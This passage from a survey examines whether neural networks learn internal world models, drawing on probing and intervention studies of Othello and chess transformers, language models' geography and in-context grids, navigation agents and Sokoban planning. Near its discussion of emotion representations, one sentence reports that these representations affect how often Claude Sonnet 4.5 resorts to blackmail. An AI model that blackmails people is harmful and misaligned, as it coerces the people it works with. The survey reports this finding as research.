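In hindsight, labeling discs "mine" or "yours" is the natural choice for the task, because the network must predict moves for whichever player is next, and these labels let it use the same rule of legality for both players. But the researchers had to think of these labels before they could probe for them. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, since a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. They also point out that whether a representation counts as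 linear depends on the labels. If the square root of a neuron's activation gave the distance between two objects, the neuron would represent distance non-linearly but distance squared linearly.

The simpler encoding also allowed simpler edits. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

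They also found that linear probes could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. This is their most relevant finding for dynamics, since the flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the current one. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced errors, measured against a board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. However, although the network represents the most recent change, it doesn't build up the board by applying a rule at every move. It can't, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers.

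The network's internal board does not explain every prediction, and the network seems to combine this world model with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most of the board is full, and a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the internal board in the second half of games still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

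### Chess, and the skill of the players

Random games are artificial data, and attempts to repeat the linear edits on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games gave poor results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version had trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The networks read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character. Because "Nf3" gives only a knight's destination, the network must infer from earlier moves whether a knight can reach that square.

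The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Karvonen trained linear probes to identify the piece on each square, with separate probes for White's and Black's turns. He also trained a probe to distinguish players rated above 2050 from those rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength.

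| Network | Contents of a square | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The network's latent state includes the skill of the players who produced the data as well as the position of the pieces, even though the rules of chess don't refer to skill and the input never included ratings. A strong player and a beginner choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their skill improves the network's predictions. This is consistent with the argument from compression.

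Both kinds of information affected the output. Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations. This edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. In one example, deleting a pawn also made neighbouring pawns harder to read from the activations.

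He also added a direction that separates high-rated from low-rated games. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, adding the direction raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it reduced the rate to 11.9%. One explanation is that random openings look like the work of poor players, so the network predicts more poor moves unless something raises its estimate of the players' skill.

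These probes decode the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues instead looked for representations of future moves inside an engine that receives the board in its input.

### A board assembled from local rules

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers analyzed Othello-GPT's layers and proposed that it computes the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applied when a player had placed a disc on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 was empty, and it shifted the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule was often right, and when it was wrong, later layers usually corrected the error.

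They found similar specialisation in how the network works out legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make some move legal. For about three quarters of these patterns, a neuron in one of three middle-to-late layers detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns for the same move, almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves. Their best guess was that the network is a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

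Others replied that a collection of local rules can be an algorithm. A fast electronic circuit for adding large numbers consists of many simple parallel operations, none of which looks like addition. A transformer's structure particularly favors this approach. The finished board after move 20 is in a late layer, so the early layers that process move 21 can't access it and have to use partly computed boards. Rules that are usually right, with later rules to correct them, may be close to the best method available to such a network.

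This reply is a convincing defence of the claim that the board state can be read from the network. Unlike heuristics that would take the place of a world model, the local rules in Othello-GPT jointly produce a representation of all 64 squares, and editing that representation changes the network's moves. The evidence for local rules is therefore mainly about how the network computes its board, and doesn't show that it lacks one.

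But how the network computes its answer affects where it fails. A collection of rules is right only if the rules' errors cancel out. Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate comes from ordinary games, in which several rules may seldom fail together, so testing for such failures requires searching for games in which they do.

### Searching for games that break the network

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran this kind of search on 24 chess networks with 86 million weights each. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation, so a single counterexample shows that a network isn't sound.

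They look for counterexamples by playing against the network. After a ten-move opening from the training data, the attacker plays White, always making legal moves, and the network replies as Black. For each possible move, the attacker checks how much probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The attack succeeds when the network makes an illegal move.

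The networks were trained on six sets of games. Three contained random legal moves, and the others came from strong players, the Stockfish program and Lichess. For some of the networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the table gives the share of 1,000 games in which each made an illegal move. The first two columns of results are for comparison, with White moving at random in one and playing the legal move to which the network assigns the highest probability in the other.

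| Training games | Random moves | Network's own likeliest moves | Moves chosen to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 41.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 10.7% | 28.7% | about 39% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. This is partly because small error rates add up over a game. If 99.75% of a network's replies are legal and its errors are independent, it still makes an illegal move in about 17% of games with 75 replies. A failure rate of 97% is too high to explain this way, and depends on steering the network towards positions it handles badly.

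The Lichess network looks much more reliable, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because its games returned to familiar kinds of position, where good players' habits leave only a few plausible moves. When they replaced the opening from the training data with random legal moves, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The network's representation therefore does not work equally well for all legal games.

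Some of the networks were trained on a different objective, predicting all legal moves at once. Many of these became very unreliable as soon as a game was longer than any in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the networks lack an abstract board that is independent of sequence length. But the failures could have another cause. Networks of the GPT-2 type learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are untrained, so even a good method for tracking the board could fail there.

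They also argue that in most of their networks, the board that probes recover plays no causal part in choosing moves. An attacker that tried to maximise the probe's error did worse than random moves against the network trained on 10 million random games, succeeding in 54.1% of games. When that attack produced an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the network often moved illegally even though the probe had read the relevant squares correctly. Training the network to predict the board as well as the moves barely improved soundness. The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's board were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the next prediction.

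This seems to contradict the edits by Karvonen and by Nanda and colleagues, which did change the moves. A likely reason is that Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer. The network only calculates probabilities after that, so no later layer could use the board to choose a move. In Karvonen's networks, the board was most readable after layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and some later layers could still use it. The failures under attack are strong evidence that the networks' models of chess are incomplete, but the last-layer probes do little to show that the networks don't use a board at all.

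### Other architectures and other rules

Most of the Othello results come from one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including much larger ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. Training on ordinary text first often made the results worse. GPT-2, for example, had an error rate of 5.6% on championship games when it started from random weights and 13.6% when it had first trained on text.

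When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates on synthetic games rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard link this increase to strategy and longer-term planning, but making two legal moves requires no strategy. For a network that tracks the board, the second move should be one more next-move prediction, so the increase is puzzling and is some evidence that the models don't track the board with full reliability.

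Yuan and Søgaard's main new evidence is that different models represent the same games similarly. They found a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the results matched. When they found the map without using matched examples, the similarities ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. This is probably weaker support for a world model than the earlier probes, although they consider it stronger. Two models can have similar activations without either one representing the board correctly. The activations came from the last layer, where they might be similar because the models predict similar moves. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their moves on synthetic games were still illegal.

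Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer transformers on equal mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games.

The network represented both boards in nearly the same way. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. Editing the network's representation of one game's board with a probe trained on the other game worked almost as well as using the probe trained on the same game. The representations differed mainly for squares whose state often differs between the two games.

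The network shares one board representation between these two games, but Chawla and colleagues located a part of the network that tells the games apart. This circuit runs from the fourth layer through a single attention head in the fifth. They tested it on sequences that were legal in both games, looking only at next moves that would be legal in one game but not the other. Of the probability the network gave these moves, 0.48 went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit's activations one way raised that share to 0.68, and pushing them the other way cut it to 0.01.

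Another pair of games had the same rules but different names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions initially had a similarity of 0.03. After the rotation that best aligned them, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The representation therefore depends on the structure of the game and not on the particular tokens.

The network did not always represent both boards. In a third variant, moves delete trapped discs instead of flipping them, and random games rarely stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 to be ambiguous, meaning legal under both sets of rules, at move 10. On ambiguous sequences, a probe could read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. This is the result we would expect from the argument from compression, because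 tracking the variant's board on such rare sequences would hardly ever improve the network's predictions.

### Why one game cannot test task diversity

The experiment with pairs of games comes closest to testing the argument about task diversity. Its results fit part of that argument, because the network reused one representation instead of building two. But probes could also read the board from networks trained on a single game, slightly more accurately than from the mixed networks, so adding a second game can't have been what made the network represent the board. Chawla and colleagues also tested only pairs of games, in equal proportions and with one network design.

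The other experiments don't vary the number of tasks. Training on larger sets of games made the chess networks more reliable, but the extra games were more examples of the same task. Even a single game like Othello amounts to many related tasks, since whether a square is a legal move can depend on discs in eight directions. Board games are also an unusually favourable case for a world model, because the board is small and the moves completely determine its state.

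A better test would train several networks on the same games but vary how much each has to predict. One network could predict only whether a particular corner is a legal move, another could do this for ten squares, and a third for all sixty. If task diversity produces the internal representation of the board, probes should recover squares far from that corner much less accurately from the first network than from the others.

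## Do large language models represent the world their text describes?

Language models learn to predict text on almost every subject, a far more varied task than predicting the moves of one game. If more varied tasks make a network more likely to develop a world model, as the multitask scaling hypothesis implies, language models should be among the networks most likely to have one.

Large language models could have two kinds of information about the world. One is knowledge stored in the weights, such as where Nairobi is. The other is the state of a situation described in the prompt, such as which beakers are empty after somebody pours out two of them. This state can appear only in the activations.

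### Beakers and treasure chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied whether language models represent the situations described in a prompt. They used BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on large collections of text, and two sets of simple stories, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy story lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A TextWorld story follows a player in a text game who explores rooms, opens containers and picks things up.

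After the models were trained further to continue such stories, a linear probe classified statements such as "the second beaker has 1 green". For Alchemy, the probe received only the activations at the words that gave a beaker's initial contents. It could recover the final contents from these activations only if the network had combined those words with the later instructions.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: beakers correct | Alchemy: whole states correct | TextWorld: entities correct | TextWorld: whole states correct |
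|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Trained on the stories only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The scores for single beakers are weaker evidence of tracking than they look, because most beakers end up as they began. The scores for whole states are better evidence, though even T5 represented every beaker correctly in only one story in seven. Most of the ability came from training on ordinary text, since T5 still got 74.1% of beakers and 94.3% of TextWorld entities right without further training on the stories.

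Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. They wrote two stories with the same initial beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. They took the activations for the second beaker's description from the second story and inserted them into the first story. If the activations represent contents, the model should treat both beakers as empty and stop generating text in which someone pours from either. The share of continuations consistent with two empty beakers rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

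This is good evidence that the models use some information tied to each beaker. But every edit involved a beaker that a single instruction had emptied, so a simple mark for "drained" would have worked as well as a record of amounts. The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* evaluated language models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of with a probe, and reports results contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas. It found that adding the true state to the training text significantly improved both the models' state predictions and their language modelling.

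### A map and a calendar

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for stored knowledge in Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through the models and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from those activations. The table gives R² on names and headlines not used to train the probes.

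| What the probe predicted | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer read the information only a little better than linear probes did. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, which suggests that the network retrieves the location whenever it reads the name. Probes also scored much higher on Llama-2 than on Pythia, a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. The argument from task diversity would predict this, but the two families' training text differs in amount as well as variety.

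Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a convincing map even if the network did not represent coordinates. Suppose the network represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn to output a latitude of 46° for the French direction and −25° for the Australian one, and so supply all of the map's geometry itself.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the 70-billion-weight model, the score was 0.071 when the probe's training included the country and 0.164 when it did not. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and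 Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the network could still represent a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

They also found individual neurons whose activity varies with place or date, and report that basic interventions on these neurons suggest that the model uses these features. But an effect from one neuron is far from enough to show that the model uses the coordinates the probe recovers.

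### The same map from word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated these tests with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word one vector, the same in every context, that summarises which other words occur near it in a large body of text. The vector for "Lake Victoria" is the average of the vectors for "lake" and "Victoria", and no network processes the name.

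If a probe can recover the coordinates of places from averaged word vectors, its success with Llama-2 does not require anything beyond word associations. Barenholtz tested such averages on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using their type of probe and their split between training and test items. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

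Two places that share a name have the same average, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The next table covers only the places and people with such a vector.

| Representation | Coordinates: R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death: R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
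| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2's on dates, but they have two advantages. Each vector already corresponds to the right place or person, whereas a language model must determine this from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. In addition, R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so it hides a large difference in precision. Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors, and Llama-2's is less than a third.

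### What remains after word association

Most of the variation in the data is between countries or centuries, not within them. Predicting every place's coordinates as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting every year of death as the average for its true century gives an R² of 1.00. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a model represents anything finer than country or century.

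To test for finer knowledge, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. Within countries, Llama-2's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation ordered people much better than chance. He concludes that the language models are better mostly at coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide.

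That conclusion is a little too strong for places. Most of an ordinary probe's score comes from getting the country right, so it may miss smaller differences. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the remaining static structure as well reduced them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some geography within countries that these word vectors do not account for, though it might consist of smaller groups such as states and provinces.

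A harder test is to leave a whole continent out of the probe's training data, then use the probe to predict the coordinates of places there. Every representation did worse on this test than predicting the same average location for every place. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A linear probe could fail on longitude even with a perfect three-dimensional map, because longitude is not a linear function of position on a globe. Latitude is much closer to linear, so the failure there is evidence against a single global coordinate system. On held-out periods of history, Llama-2 did slightly better than predicting the average (R² = 0.19), while the static vectors did worse.

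Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy cannot establish that a language model has a world model, not that it lacks one. One could object that he treats word associations and a model of the world as alternatives. Words for neighbouring places occur together partly because the places are neighbours, so a compressed record of associations should contain a blurred map, much as the shortest description of a table of distances does. In the weakest sense of "world model", the static word vectors may have one too. The baseline does undermine the claim that a language model's layers must have built the map, because a good part of it is available before they do any processing, although they sharpen it considerably.

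The same baseline applies to newer models. As Barenholtz recounts, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story feels, even when the story never names it. A character's emotion is a latent state, but it can often be identified without following the story, because a story about grief uses words related to grief even if the word "grief" never appears. On similar stories written by another model, averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

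Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these representations influence Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail. This is causal evidence, which static vectors could not provide, and it comes from a much larger model than Llama-2. However, an effect on Claude's own behaviour does not show that Claude uses the representations to keep track of a character.

### A world that exists only in the prompt

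Researchers can avoid stored associations by inventing a world in the prompt. For example, they can put an unrelated word in each cell of a four-by-four grid, move at random between neighbouring cells, and list the words they pass. Ordinary text doesn't make "city" a neighbour of "wing", so a model can learn the layout only from the list. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues found that as such a list grows longer, a language model's activations for the words come to reflect their places on the grid.

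Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, confirmed this in four open models, three from the Gemma 3 family and one called OLMo 2. One of their measures is the normalised Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. For four words in a row, with activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, the neighbours contribute 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and all six pairs contribute 20, so E is 0.15. If the same activations belonged to the words in random order, E would average 0.5. A low value means that neighbours on the grid have similar activations.

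They then tested whether the models could use the layout. When the list was at the start of the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, the model reliably produced a valid neighbour. When the list was in the user's message and the model had to reply with the next word, it did much worse, although its activations reflected the grid equally well. The first result doesn't require a map, since a network can find a valid neighbour by copying whatever followed the same word earlier. The second result is more puzzling because copying would have worked there too.

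In a harder task, models were given the walk and then several pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two cells down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Even this may overstate their ability, because six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that only avoids words already used would score 33% by guessing among the remaining three.

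When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The models could therefore often infer the rule but not apply it to a layout they had inferred themselves. The words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less faithfully than the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model does not use them to produce its answer.

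Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were tested on the same task: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were nearly perfect, so the rule itself was not the difficulty. When asked to describe the layout, they usually recognised a grid of the right size. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the examples mapped one position to another, raised accuracy, but not to 100%.

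Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the experiment can't show whether the models had an accurate map but failed to use it. It does show that writing out intermediate steps did not reliably make up for the problem.

### Solved examples from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models do considerably better when the prompt shows them up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each solved problem had its own walk, examples of the rule, correct answer and arrangement of words on the grid, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. Accuracy rose in all nine open and closed models they describe in most detail. In Qwen3 models, it rose even when the solved problems used grids of other shapes.

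The demonstrations changed the directions that held the map but did not improve the map itself. A probe identified neighbouring words about equally well with and without demonstrations, but a probe trained with them failed on activations from prompts without them. The network's representations of the words in the example pairs also came to reflect the grid more closely, and at the last token before the answer, its attention shifted from the example pairs towards the walk.

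Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the model used the map by repeatedly erasing the directions from which a probe could read it. They compared the damage with the effect of erasing equally large components in random directions. In 12 of 15 combinations of Qwen3 model and grid, the damage from erasing the map increased significantly relative to the random control when the prompt included 16 demonstrations.

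In the smallest model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 11% without demonstrations and 10% with them. Random erasure lowered it by 20% without demonstrations and 5% with them. Erasing the map became more harmful relative to random erasure because the model became more robust to random damage, while its dependence on the map stayed about the same. With demonstrations, erasing the map did more harm than random erasure in only 9 of the 15 combinations. This is modest evidence that these models use the map, and it leaves most of the improvement unexplained.

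Elimination probably explains much of the Qwen3 models' performance. They did nearly as well when Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours. The models had apparently learned from the demonstrations that the answer is usually a word missing from the examples.

Stronger models relied on more than this. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled, so they must have used the order of the words. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra scored over 80%, with its reasoning turned off and almost no room to write out steps. That score is higher than any the 2025 reasoning models got on grids, but the prompts differ too much to tell how much the models themselves have improved. Demonstrations also raised smaller models' scores on visual puzzles, web tasks and Othello. Without probes or interventions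 on those tasks, we can't tell whether the models made better use of a representation or learned what kind of answer to give.

### State, use and dynamics

There is good evidence that language models have world models in the weakest sense of the term. Probes can read the approximate location of a city, the contents of a beaker and the layout of an invented grid from a model's activations. The invented grids are the most convincing case, because their layouts cannot come from static word associations.

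Evidence that models use these representations is less consistent. It is strongest for the beakers, where an edit changed the continuation in a specific way, and weaker for the grids, where a model can represent the layout accurately and still answer without using it. For real geography, the probes provide little evidence of use, and the interventions targeted single neurons.

None of these studies establishes that a language model has learned dynamics. A map of cities is static, and Matsutani and colleagues limit their claim to static structure. The beaker study comes closest, since the network must somehow combine the initial contents with the instructions. A direct test would edit the network's representation of one beaker's contents halfway through a story, before that beaker is poured into another. If the network has learned a rule for pouring, it should then represent the second beaker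 as containing the edited amount and colour, although the text mentions neither.

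## Do agents trained by reward model their surroundings?

A network trained to predict text or chess moves gets feedback on its prediction at every token. An agent trained by reward learns only from the reward its actions bring, and its loss includes no term for how accurately it models the environment. Most of the agents researchers have examined are also "model-free", meaning they were built without a separate module for predicting future states. The theorems about capable agents concern what an agent's choices reveal, so researchers need probes and interventions to find out what its network represents.

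### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to cross 3D replicas of real houses without vision. The agent received its own position and heading, and the goal's location relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10° or stop. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. The wall layout was a latent state, because the agent could detect a wall only by trying to move and getting less far than expected.

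In houses that were not part of its training, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues also measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path, counting failures as zero. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent travels 20, it scores 50%. The agent averaged 62.9%, compared with 46% for a hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits, even when an oracle chose which way to turn at each wall. The agent almost never succeeded without memory, and its performance improved as its memory lengthened, up to about 1,000 steps.

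A linear classifier could tell from the agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision. A map contains much more than that, so Wijmans and colleagues also tried transplanting memories. When an agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to repeat such trips using a transplanted memory. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%. With memory from an untrained network that they had led along the same route, its efficiency was about 13 points lower, no better than with an empty memory. The second agent could also use the first agent's memory for the return trip, and it took shortcuts through space that the first agent had never crossed. The memory must therefore hold more than a list of successful moves.

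The researchers then trained a decoder to draw the floor plan near the agent's route from its final memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% (the shared area divided by the area covered by either), compared with 12.5% when the decoder used an untrained agent's memory. The difference reflects what the agent learned, because in both cases the decoder could draw on what it had learned about typical houses, for example to guess that a wall on one side of a corridor had another opposite it.

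The map is rough and selective. Past positions were harder to decode if they belonged to a detour, which suggests that the memory keeps mainly what helps the agent reach its goal. For agents with a depth camera, Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a map. Maps decoded from a trained memory overlapped slightly less with the real layout than maps decoded from an untrained one (40.1% and 42.9%), although another measure of accuracy was higher for the trained memory (61.8% and 53.1%). They conjecture that maps emerge only when the problem has no easier solution. An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it, so good navigation alone is weak evidence of a stored map.

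### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent would therefore benefit from representing future states, though it sees the whole board and doesn't need to infer the present one.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three recurrent layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through all its layers three times before each action, and each run is called a tick.

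Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction. They trained others to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. A probe that used only the 32 numbers at a square did far better than one that used the raw board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes that led the boxes to the targets, which they describe as the agent's plan.

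The agent builds its plan over successive ticks, extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted its actions more accurately. Waiting also helps the agent solve more levels, and this benefit emerged in training together with the readable plan.

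To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route at the square where it begins. They counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

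| Edited layer | Agent's own route: probe directions | Agent's own route: random directions | Route of a box: probe directions | Route of a box: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit to the short route was repeated at every step, so it worked partly by continually blocking that route. But the intervention specified only the start of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the decoded plan.

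### Rules of movement in the weights

A plan specifies where a box will go, but not the rule for how pushing changes its position. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that rule in the weights of another agent of the same design. They first found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them track the future path of a box or the agent. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

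The weights between these channels extend the plan one square at a time. If a channel for pushing a box right is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend the plan backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that stop a route from growing, and the same weights carry these values back along the route, so the network drops a route that leads to a dead end.

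Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. They found similar weights in four other networks trained from different random starts. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained only on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

This is stronger evidence of dynamics than anything from the language models, and it locates the dynamics in particular weights. But the agent's design makes the rule unusually easy to learn. The network applies the same small filters at every square and its activations keep the layout of the board, so "do the same one square over" is one of the simplest rules it could learn. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

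### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network receives the board as input, so they looked for representations of later moves rather than of the current position. Reward shaped the network only indirectly, because its designers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. Those searches look ahead, so look-ahead in the network is less surprising.

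"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines about 22,500 puzzles that Leela Chess Zero's network solves and a smaller version does not. In each puzzle, move 1 is the player's, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's again. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured the effect on the network's choice of move 1. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the destination of move 3 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among squares that were neither a key destination nor altered, the most influential had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A simple probe also identified the destination of move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

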